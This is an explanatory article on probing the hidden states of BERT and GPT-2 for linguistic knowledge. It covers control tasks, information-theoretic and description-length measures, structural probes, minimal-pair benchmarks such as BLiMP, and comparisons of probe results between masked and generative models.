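# Probing GPT-2 and BERT for linguistic knowledge, and what a probe can show about a model

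## Masked and generative language models, and how a probe reads them

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's internal activations contain. A researcher takes a trained language model, records the activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a sentence, and trains a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property of the sentence from those numbers alone. The property might be whether a noun is singular or plural, or which word is the subject of a verb. If the probe predicts well on sentences it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the property.

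Much of this research concerns BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in October 2018. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, is a natural comparison because it has nearly the same parts but learned by predicting the next word in a text, whereas BERT learned by filling in missing words.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer word becomes several. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) gives the example of "linguistics", which GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, receives as "ling", "u" and "istics". BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and GPT-2 has one of 50,257.

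Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. At this point "keys" has the same vector in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as two successive additions to the vector. The first, called attention, adds a weighted sum of information from other positions in the text. The second adds the output of a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. The resulting vector for a token at a given layer is called its hidden state. The smaller of the two original BERT models has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state, so a sentence of nine tokens yields 82,944 unlabeled numbers.

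Attention makes hidden states depend on context. The fragment "s", for example, can mark a plural noun, as in "books", or a present-tense verb, as in "reads". *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) plots BERT's hidden states for this fragment in different sentences. In the higher layers, the plural and verb uses form separate clusters, although the fragment has the same entry in the embedding table in both.

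### Two training objectives

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained their model mainly to fill in blanks in text, which makes it a masked model. They picked 15% of the tokens in each stretch of text at random and had the model predict the originals. Because the mask symbol would not appear in the ordinary text that people later fed to the model, they replaced only 80% of the picked tokens with it, replaced 10% with random tokens, and left the other 10% unchanged. They also trained the model to judge whether one passage really followed another. Attention in BERT runs in both directions, so a prediction can draw on the words to the left and right of the blank. This requires blanks, because without them information about each word would leak through the layers into the model's prediction of that same word, and the task would be trivial.

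OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says that GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word from all the words before it, using 40 gigabytes of web text. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, which hides the word to be predicted without a mask symbol. The model generates text by predicting a token, appending it, and predicting again. Models of this type are called generative, causal, autoregressive or decoder-only.

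Millière's example sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" shows the difference. At every layer, GPT-2's hidden state for "keys" depends only on "The keys", while BERT's can contain information from the whole sentence, including the plural verb "are". This hardly matters for "keys", which is visibly plural, but it matters a great deal for "sheep" in "The sheep are in the field". No probe could find the number of "sheep" in GPT-2's hidden state for that word, because "The sheep" could be singular or plural. BERT's hidden state could contain the number because BERT also processes the verb.

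Generative models have since become dominant. Millière calls the decoder-only design the most common variant of the transformer, the architecture behind virtually all modern language models. Ferrando and colleagues trace how research on model internals, once centred on BERT and its relatives, shifted towards generative models as they succeeded. Researchers still use BERT and GPT-2 for practical reasons. Probing requires access to a model's hidden states. Companies that sell access to their models generally withhold these, but anyone can download BERT and GPT-2 and run them on modest hardware. Millière attributes the early concentration on BERT to its wide availability. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues still included GPT-2 among the 32 models they probed for *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025).

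The two smallest GPT-2 models also match the two BERT models in size. Devlin and colleagues gave the smaller BERT the same dimensions as OpenAI's first GPT, and called the two architectures nearly identical apart from the restriction on attention. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, then trained GPT-2 in four sizes. The smallest is equivalent to the first GPT, and the second smallest to the larger BERT. The training texts differ, because BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, while Radford and colleagues removed all Wikipedia text from GPT-2's data.

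### A probe from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BERT's hidden state for "keys" at layer 6 contains the information that the word is plural. The researcher first freezes the model's parameters. Otherwise, training on singular and plural examples might put that information into the model, and the experiment would measure the effect of its own training.

The researcher next needs labelled examples. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) studied subject-verb agreement, the match in number between a subject and its verb, and many later experiments have used their collection of Wikipedia sentences. The labels give the positions of the subject and verb and whether they are singular or plural. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) applies probes to BERT on these sentences, with separate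 sets of hidden states for nouns and verbs, since BERT might encode number differently in the two. For the question about "keys", the researcher runs a few thousand of these sentences through BERT and saves the layer-6 hidden state of each subject noun with its label.

Then the probe itself. The simplest kind is a linear classifier, which has one weight for each of the 768 numbers in the hidden state, plus a constant. It computes

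s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈ + b

where the h's are the numbers in the hidden state, the w's the weights and b the constant. A positive s means "plural" and a negative one "singular". Training adjusts the 769 parameters until the classifier gets as many of the labelled examples right as it can. Geometrically, this amounts to looking for a flat boundary in a space of 768 dimensions, with the plural nouns on one side and the singular nouns on the other.

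Finally, the researcher tests the trained probe on hidden states from new sentences, including "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", and counts the correct answers. Researchers usually repeat the whole procedure for each layer to see where in the network the property is easiest to read. On a closely related task, telling whether the object of a sentence is singular or plural, *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* reports accuracy above 82% at every layer of BERT.

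Probing dates from the mid-2010s. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the "linear classifier probe" to examine the layers of a network. Others were already training classifiers on word vectors to see which grammatical properties the classifiers could recover. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines the method formally. A model f maps an input x to an output, and f_l(x) is its representation of x at layer l. A probe g maps f_l(x) to a linguistic property z.

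The score depends on f, on g and on the examples used to train g. A probe might do well on "keys" because it has memorised which nouns are plural. One check for this is selectivity, which compares the probe's score with its score on arbitrary labels. Probes can also do more than sort words into two classes. The structural probe, for example, tests whether an entire parse tree can be recovered from the distances between hidden states.

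### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

Unlike probing, which bypasses the model's own predictions, the other main way of testing grammar looks only at those predictions. Linzen and colleagues used this method on an earlier kind of network, comparing the probabilities it gave to the singular and plural forms of a verb. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that handles agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. The two sentences form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one small respect and only one is grammatical.

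*BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), extended the approach to much of English grammar. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, in 12 categories. Some pairs test agreement ("These casseroles disgust Kayla" against "These casseroles disgusts Kayla"). Others test subtler restrictions, such as where "ever" may appear ("The truck has clearly tipped over" is grammatical, but "The truck has ever tipped over" is not). A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score, so guessing yields 50%. GPT-2 scored 81.5%, individual human judges 88.6%, and a simple model based on five-word sequences 61.2%. On subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 came within two points of the humans, but its accuracy fell by 22 points when a noun of the opposite number stood between subject and verb, as "cabinet" does in "the keys to the cabinet are".

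Minimal pairs need no extra classifier, so there is no question of whether a result comes from the classifier or the model. But Warstadt and colleagues generated their sentences from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes those sentences for low structural variety and implausible meanings. Implausibility is the lesser problem, since it affects both members of a pair equally. A bigger problem is that a good score on one set of pairs is hard to interpret. On sentences built around words like "what" and "who", the models that Warstadt and colleagues tested mostly detected when a required gap was missing but failed to detect a gap where none was allowed, though a model that had learned the general rule should do both.

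### Scoring a sentence in each kind of model

For GPT-2 the score of a sentence is the logarithm of its probability. The probability of a sequence is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(W) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

One pass through the model supplies every term. The first five terms are the same for "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and its partner with "is", because the sentences don't differ until the verb. The contrast comes entirely from the verb and the three words after it. Those later words can distort the result. Warstadt and colleagues point out that "numerous" is so much more likely after "are" than after "is" that a model could score "The cats are numerous" above its partner with "is" even if it had favoured the wrong verb. However, they found similar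 overall results when they compared probabilities at the critical word alone.

BERT offers no such sum, since its predictions use the words on both sides. The usual substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, tested at length. They mask one token, record the log-probability that the model gives to the original, restore it, move on to the next, and add up the results:

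PLL(W) = Σ log P(wₜ | all the other tokens of W)

A nine-token sentence takes nine passes, and any of the nine terms can differ between the two sentences in the pair. When the mask covers "keys" and the verb is "is", "key" becomes a better guess than "keys", so the ungrammatical sentence can score lower at the subject as well as at the verb.

The sum no longer gives the probability of a sentence, and Salazar and colleagues show how much the two quantities can differ. GPT-2 gives "San Francisco" a score of −8.693, of which −7.749 comes from predicting "San" with no preceding words. RoBERTa, a masked model closely related to BERT, gives it −1.006, because "San" is almost certain given "Francisco". Comparing these two scores would be meaningless. BLiMP avoids the problem by testing only which of two sentences the same model scores higher.

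On that measure, Salazar and colleagues found that the smaller BERT scored 84.2% and a GPT-2 about three times its size scored 82.6%. In one pair, which began "The pamphlets about Winston Churchill", a BERT model favoured "have" and GPT-2 favoured "has". Salazar and colleagues suggest that BERT benefits from the words after the verb. Here those words, "resembled those photographs", fit either verb, so the extra check at "pamphlets" may have helped BERT more.

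The method can also score rare words too highly. BERT's tokeniser splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and when the model can see the last two pieces, the first is easy to guess, even if the whole word is surprising. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, correct for this by also masking the later pieces of the same word. This raises the smaller BERT's score on BLiMP from 84.2% to 84.7%, a small gain, but the gap to GPT-2 was only 1.6 points before the correction. Researchers have not settled on one scoring method. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) tries masking one token and six tokens at a time and keeps the better result for each task, while Agarwal and colleagues use the version from Salazar and colleagues for masked models and summed log-probabilities for generative ones.

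Researchers can therefore apply both probes and minimal pairs to either kind of model, which raises two questions. The first is whether masked and generative models encode comparable knowledge of grammar, given that their hidden states draw on different words. The second is whether reading a property out of a model shows that the model uses it, so that changing the information would change the output. As Belinkov stresses, the probe and the model learn separately, and once the researcher has saved the hidden states, the experiment no longer involves the model's own predictions. A probe could detect at layer 6 that "keys" is plural even if no later layer used that information to choose between "are" and "is".

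## What a probe's score measures

A probe's accuracy means little on its own. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8% and asks what to compare that with. Suppose the probe labels nouns as singular or plural, and 85% of the nouns in the test sentences are singular. A classifier that ignored the hidden states and always answered "singular" would score only 2.8 points lower.

### Decodable information and its neighbours

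A property is decodable from a model's hidden states if a probe predicts it from them on new examples better than the same kind of probe does from a suitable baseline, such as the words alone. Whether a property is decodable is a proxy question, as the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* calls it. Researchers want to know whether a model has learned some aspect of grammar, but a probe tests only whether the model encodes it in a form that this particular probe can extract.

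Information can be present in principle without being decodable. An encrypted letter contains everything in the original, since someone with unlimited time could recover it, but no simple classifier could identify its topic. Ease of extraction differs from both and is a matter of degree. Two layers may both support an accurate probe even though one requires a hundred training examples and the other a hundred thousand.

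Some of a probe's success may also come from what it learned in its own training. For example, a probe can learn from its labelled examples that "often" is an adverb. To tag "often" correctly in "Keys often rust", it then needs only a hidden state that identifies the word. Such a probe could tag most English words correctly even if the model had never sorted words into parts of speech.

### Baselines

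The simplest baseline is therefore the identity of the word. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) measured how much it explains. They trained probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages and measured the uncertainty in bits. An English word's part of speech starts with 3.61 bits of uncertainty, about as much as a choice among twelve equally likely options. Knowing the word reduces this to 0.64 bits.

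Static word vectors are a tougher baseline. Each word has the same vector in every sentence, but similar words have similar vectors, so a probe can generalise to words outside its training data. With fastText, a popular set of these vectors, 0.39 bits remained, compared with 0.23 for hidden states from a multilingual version of BERT. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that parts of speech make a poor test, because most words are hardly ambiguous. BERT had a clearer advantage on dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. In English, 0.45 of the initial 4.48 bits remained with BERT, compared with 1.00 with fastText.

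An untrained model is also a useful baseline, because a network with random weights has learned nothing about language but still mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector, which a probe can exploit. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. ELMo has context-free word vectors and, above them, two layers that add context from both directions. When Hewitt and Liang replaced those two layers with an untrained one, a linear probe still tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's lower layer and 96.6% on its upper one. The gap was wider when the probe had to find which word each word depends on in the parse tree. It scored 79.9% on the untrained layer, compared with 89.7% on ELMo's lower layer and 84.5% on its upper one.

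### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang also proposed a test of the probe itself. To build a control task, they give every word in the vocabulary a random label and keep that label wherever the word appears. "Rust" might count as an adverb in every sentence and "keys" as a preposition. The possible labels are the same 45 part-of-speech tags as in the real task, in similar proportions. Nothing in ELMo's training could have prepared its hidden states for these labels, so a probe can get them right only by identifying each word and memorising its label. The probe's score on this task shows how much it can do by memory, and selectivity is the difference:

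selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results for ELMo's lower layer, in per cent. On parts of speech, they compared a linear probe, which has about 46,000 weights, with a probe that has a hidden layer of 1,000 units and over a million weights. In the dependency task, the probe has to find the word that each word depends on. In the control version, a rule chosen at random for each word attaches it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe is the closest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words.

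| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the extra million weights raise the score on the real task by a tenth of a point and the score on the control by more than 21 points. Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe able to memorise arbitrary labels this well could also have memorised much of the real task, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. They prefer probes that do well on the real task and badly on the control.

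Hewitt and Liang still see a use for larger probes. On dependencies, the larger probe is 3.3 points more accurate, which they take as a sign that ELMo encodes some information about trees that a bilinear probe can't reach. They advise restricting the probe as far as accuracy on the real task allows. With 10 hidden units rather than 1,000, the part-of-speech probe still reached 97.2% accuracy, and its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6.

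Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's lower layer than on its upper one, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the lower layer and 31.4 on the upper. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the lower layer, so the probe's extra accuracy there may come from memorising words.

Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so that only position still helps predict the label.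 All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

### The argument for larger probes

Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for selective probes. Their argument starts from a definition: to ask how much a hidden state R reveals about a label T is to ask for the mutual information between the two,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(T | R) the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer of the hidden state. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because that would require the true probabilities. A probe provides an estimate. If it gives the correct label a probability q, its cost on that example is −log₂ q bits, and its average cost, H_q(T | R), can't be lower than H(T | R), because no predictor beats the true probabilities on average. It follows that

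I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the probe that predicts best gives the tightest bound. BERT's hidden states carry at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits of information about English parts of speech. A researcher who wants to measure information should use the best probe available, however large, because limiting its size only makes the estimate worse. Hewitt and Liang asked whether the hidden states encode linguistic structure or the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn to predict the labels from hidden states only if the hidden states carry information about them.

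They also object to control tasks themselves. In a control task "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so context never matters and the best solution is a lookup table. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states can't encode random labels. This objection has some merit, since a hidden state that identifies the word also determines its random label.

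In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Pimentel and colleagues also use controls, but they alter the hidden states rather than the labels, removing the context and measuring how much information is lost. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as they are random.

### Why a hidden state contains no more than the sentence

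The definition has an awkward consequence, which Pimentel and colleagues draw themselves. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence alone, and the same sentence always produces the same vectors. Anyone who has the sentence could therefore run BERT on it and obtain the hidden states, so the hidden states can't reveal anything about a label that the sentence S does not. This is a case of the data-processing inequality:

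I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S))

We can safely assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors. Some function could then also recover the sentence from the vectors, so the two sides are equal.

If "BERT knows syntax" means that its hidden states contain information about syntax, the same is true of the plain text, which contains at least as much. It is also true of an untrained network, provided that its random weights give different sentences different hidden states. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that perfect probes would teach us only about language, not about the model. GPT-2 reads left to right, so its hidden state at each token is limited to the information in the text up to that token, rather than in the whole sentence.

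The argument is valid, but it seems to count against the definition more than against probing. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that a system which gave every sentence a unique serial number would have the same mutual information with any label as BERT does. BERT's hidden states are more useful because its layers have done work that makes the label easier to read. To measure this they extend an idea from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), in which the observer may use only functions from a chosen family V, for instance linear classifiers:

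I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Here H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss that any function in V can achieve when predicting T from R. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V is restricted, computation can create usable information, so BERT's hidden states can contain more of it than the sentence does. The choice of probe is then a hypothesis about how the model stores the property, and two researchers with different hypotheses can get different scores without either being wrong.

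Pimentel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and call for future work on a rigorous measure of ease of extraction. Their own results show why one is needed. In Basque, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, while the probe on fastText left 0.29. A perfect probe would do at least as well on BERT, because BERT's hidden state determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. The information was evidently harder to extract from BERT with a probe trained on about 73,000 words.

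### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the effort of extracting the labels in the score. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is zero bits when p is 1 and one bit when p is ½. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it. If the hidden states have a clear structure with respect to the labels, a simple probe is enough, and the total is small.

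Voita and Titov calculate the total in two ways. The variational code counts the information in the probe's weights and charges less for weights that need little precision. In the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends a block of labels without using a probe, both of them train the same probe on that block, she uses it to send the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The length is

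L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | hidden states in block i + 1)

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ the size of the opening block, and pᵢ the probe trained on blocks 1 to i.

In an invented example, Alice sends labels marking 800 nouns as singular or plural. Probes trained on all 800 reach 97% accuracy on new sentences with hidden states from either layer 6 or layer 12. With a probe that is 97% confident and right 97% of the time, Alice needs about 0.2 bits per label. The layer 6 probe reaches that level after 100 examples, while the layer 12 probe improves slowly.

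| Labels sent | Examples available for training | Bits per label, layer 6 | Bits per label, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total length | | 240 bits | 430 bits |

The accuracies are equal, but the layer-12 code is almost twice as long. If Bob already had the finished probes, the code for either layer would take 0.2 × 800 = 160 bits. The remaining 80 bits for layer 6 and 270 bits for layer 12 come from having to learn the rule.

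Real probes show the same pattern. On ELMo's context-free vectors, Voita and Titov's probe scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech labels and 96.3% on random ones. The variational code took 163,000 bits for the real labels and 267,000 for the random ones. On the lower contextual layer, the probe scored 97.5% on the real labels and 91.9% on the random ones, and the code lengths were 85,000 and 470,000 bits. Across ten probe designs tested on the context-free vectors, accuracy favoured the random labels in eight, and description length never did.

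A large probe is acceptable as long as its score accounts for its complexity, so there is much less reason to argue over probe size. However, Hewitt and colleagues note that researchers still have to choose a family of probes, and that penalizing complexity plays much the same role as restricting that family.

### The structural probe

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the structural probe, which looks for entire parse trees in hidden states. In a dependency tree, an edge joins each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. In "Keys often rust", "keys" and "often" both depend on "rust", so each is at distance 1 from it, and they are at distance 2 from each other. The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, except for the direction of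 its edges.

The structural probe is a matrix B that converts hidden states into new vectors, chosen so that the squared distance between two words' vectors comes as close as possible to their distance in the tree:

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

That is, subtract one hidden state from the other, multiply by B, square the resulting numbers and add them up. Training adjusts B to minimise

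Σ over sentences of (1/n²) Σ over i, j of |d_T(wᵢ, wⱼ) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)²|

where d_T is the distance in the tree and n the number of words in the sentence. The same B has to work for every sentence.

Suppose each hidden state has only three numbers, where "keys" is (1, 0, 5), "often" is (0, 1, 4) and "rust" is (0, 0, 1). If B has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), multiplying by B keeps the first two numbers and drops the third, which might encode something other than syntax.

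| Pair | Distance in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys – often | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| keys – rust | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| often – rust | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Hewitt and Manning turn the distances into a tree by connecting all the words with the smallest possible total distance, which gives the minimum spanning tree. Before B, this tree follows the word order, linking "keys" to "often" and "often" to "rust". After B, it correctly links both "keys" and "often" to "rust". The usual score is the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS), the share of the correct tree's edges that the probe recovers. In this example, it is 50% before B (one of two edges) and 100% after.

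On newspaper sentences, the best layer of the larger BERT reached a UUAS of 82.5%, compared with 79.8% for the smaller BERT and 77.0% for ELMo. Linking each word to the next one gives 48.9%, and an untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors gave 59.8%, so training accounts for about 17 points of ELMo's score. The trees also take up few dimensions, since letting B produce vectors of more than 64 or 128 numbers brought no improvement. Hewitt and Manning expect that a deep probe network would recover trees more accurately, but they wanted to test the stricter claim that distances in one linear transformation of the hidden states match distances in the tree.

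This probe's average scores hide some of its weaknesses. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues tested structural probes on the larger BERT and two generative models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7b, and found that the probes were biased toward linking nearby words. When adverbs separated the subject from the verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes did far better overall than the raw hidden states without B, but only about as well on very deep parts of a tree. How predictable a word was made little difference, which is some evidence that the probes pick up more than common word combinations. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) uses nonsense words to test whether probes rely on such combinations.

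### Correlated properties and the encoding probe

Word identity and part of speech go together so closely that a probe for one may really be reading the other. The obvious remedy is to subtract the score of a word-identity baseline, but Hewitt and colleagues show how this can mislead. A layer that encoded part of speech only for ambiguous words would score below the baseline, because most words are unambiguous, even though it contained exactly the information that context adds. They therefore give the probe the context-free word vector w as well as the hidden state h, and compare its performance with that of a probe that has w and a row of zeros:

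conditional score = Perf([w; h]) − Perf([w; 0])

In RoBERTa, subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. The conditional score showed that only the information already available from the word itself fades, while the information from context lasts much deeper into the network.

In *Beyond Decodability*, posted in May 2026, Shen, Bentum and colleagues reverse the direction of probing with an encoding probe, which uses linear regression to predict the hidden state from a list of properties. They measure its error as the share of the variation in the hidden states that it fails to explain. They then remove one group of properties, refit the regression and measure how much the error rises. If the group only duplicated the others, the error should barely change.

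The method also measures different properties on a common scale, which decoding accuracy does not. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but removing information about speech sounds harmed the reconstruction more than removing the speaker's identity did. So a property can be easy to decode from hidden states even if it accounts for little of what they contain.

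For BERT, Shen and colleagues used about 180,000 tokens of audiobook text. FastText vectors represented lexical information, and the syntactic group included each word's part of speech, dependency label and depth in the tree. In every layer, removing the lexical group raised the error more than removing the syntactic group did. But removing the syntactic group also raised the error, even when the fastText vectors remained, so word identity does not explain all the syntactic information that probes find in BERT.

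The second finding is more secure than the first. Shen and colleagues warn that a group's measured contribution depends on how many numbers it contains and how much information they carry, which makes the ranking of lexical above syntactic information hard to interpret. The syntactic group also included each word's position and the length of the sentence. BERT receives every token's position as input, so some of what the regression attributes to syntax may just be word order.

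## What probes find in GPT-2 and in BERT

In almost every direct comparison, probes score higher on BERT than on GPT-2 or its predecessor. BERT's lead is sometimes under one percentage point and in one case over forty, depending on the property and the probe. One reason is that GPT-2 computes a word's hidden state only from that word and the words to its left. But BERT also leads on some tasks where the words to the right don't matter, which is harder to explain.

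### The first comparisons

Researchers first compared the two kinds of model in 2019, when GPT-2 had just come out. They used the original GPT, which is the same size as the smaller BERT.

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, introduced edge probing. The probe receives the hidden states for one or two marked stretches of a sentence and has to label them. In "Atmosphere is always fun", for example, it receives the hidden states for "Atmosphere" and "fun" and should label "Atmosphere" as the subject. It receives nothing else from the sentence, so any information about the other words must come from those hidden states. The probe is a small network with a hidden layer, and its input is a weighted mixture of all the model's layers. For comparison, Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on each model's context-free token vectors.

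They report F1, which combines precision P (the share of the probe's labels that are correct) with recall R (the share of the correct labels that the probe finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives F1 scores as percentages for the original GPT and the smaller BERT. The averages also include four tasks that depend more on meaning.

| Task | GPT, tokens alone | GPT, in context | BERT, tokens alone | BERT, in context |
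|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.2 | 95.0 | 88.4 | 96.7 |
| Type of phrase | 65.1 | 84.6 | 68.4 | 86.7 |
| Dependency label | 77.7 | 94.1 | 80.1 | 95.1 |
| Type of named entity | 88.6 | 92.5 | 90.9 | 96.2 |
| Semantic role | 67.7 | 89.7 | 75.4 | 91.3 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 71.8 | 86.3 | 74.9 | 90.2 |
| Average of ten tasks | 73.0 | 84.4 | 75.1 | 86.3 |

BERT scores higher than GPT on every task, by 1.9 points on average. But its context-free vectors already score 2.1 points higher than GPT's, so context adds about as much in GPT (11.4 points) as in BERT (11.2). Subtracting a baseline can mislead, as Hewitt and colleagues showed, and equal gains may not reflect equal amounts of information. Still, these results give little reason to think that BERT extracts much more grammar from context than GPT does. Both models are also weak on sentences like "Characters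 entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", where the probe has to decide whether "they" means the characters or the audiences. The probe scored 53.8 with GPT and 54.9 with BERT, hardly better than with the context-free vectors.

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, found a much larger gap. They used linear probes on one layer at a time and reported the best layer's score for each task. Over ten tasks, most of which involve labelling a single word, GPT averaged 75.0 and the smaller BERT 84.1. GloVe, a set of static word vectors, averaged 59.9. Part of the gap comes from capitalization rather than grammar. OpenAI had trained GPT on lowercased text, whereas this version of BERT kept capital letters, which help to identify names. On named entities, GPT scored 58.1 and BERT 82.7. Without that task, BERT's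 average lead falls from 9.1 points to 7.4.

Liu and colleagues attribute GPT's lower scores to its left-to-right training, and the pattern across tasks supports this explanation. In one task, the probe predicts whether an event took place. For example, "Jo didn't remember to leave" implies that Jo stayed, while "Jo didn't remember leaving" implies that Jo left. The deciding words come no later than the event's verb, and GPT is only 1.1 points behind BERT. GPT is 13.4 points behind on another task, which asks what a preposition expresses. In "I was booked for 2 nights", the words "2 nights" show that "for" introduces a duration, but GPT's hidden state for "for" can't include them because they come later. GPT is also 11 points behind on supertags, detailed labels that record, among other things, whether a verb takes an object, which in English usually follows the verb.

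The same reasoning may explain why Tenney and colleagues found a smaller gap. When their probe labels a pair of words, it receives the hidden states of both. In "Atmosphere is always fun", GPT's hidden state for "fun" can draw on the whole sentence, so GPT is at little disadvantage from reading left to right.

### Similar profiles across layers

GPT-2 and BERT look most alike when researchers compare the layers where each property is easiest to decode. *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (Oota, Gupta and Toneva, 2022) used both models to predict the brain activity of 18 people listening to a story. It also probed all 12 layers of each model for six properties of the story's sentences. The table gives the highest accuracy for each property, in per cent, with the layer in brackets. "Top constituents" means the sequence of phrases at the top of the parse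 tree.

| Property | Chance | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 42.8 | 74.7 (1) | 54.1 (1) |
| Depth of the parse tree | 50.4 | 79.0 (6) | 68.7 (7) |
| Top constituents | 53.6 | 80.2 (6 and 7) | 62.2 (6) |
| Tense of the main verb | 66.3 | 88.9 (10) | 78.2 (9) |
| Number of the subject | 83.2 | 96.9 (11) | 90.6 (11) |
| Number of the object | 80.8 | 95.1 (8) | 89.1 (9) |

The best layer for each property never differs by more than one between BERT and GPT-2. Oota and colleagues describe the same progression in both models, from surface properties in the lower layers through syntax in the middle to tense and number higher up. Some of these peaks are very slight. GPT-2's accuracy on top constituents varies by less than two points across all 12 layers, so it hardly matters that layer 6 scores highest. Accuracy on the subject's number rises more clearly, from 92.1% to 96.9%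 in BERT and from 83.6% to 90.6% in GPT-2.

GPT-2 still scores 6 to 21 points lower than BERT on all six properties. This time BERT's access to later words can't be the reason, because Oota and colleagues imitated listening by giving both models only the current word and up to 20 words before it. Probes on BERT's hidden states did better even though BERT had always had the later words in training.

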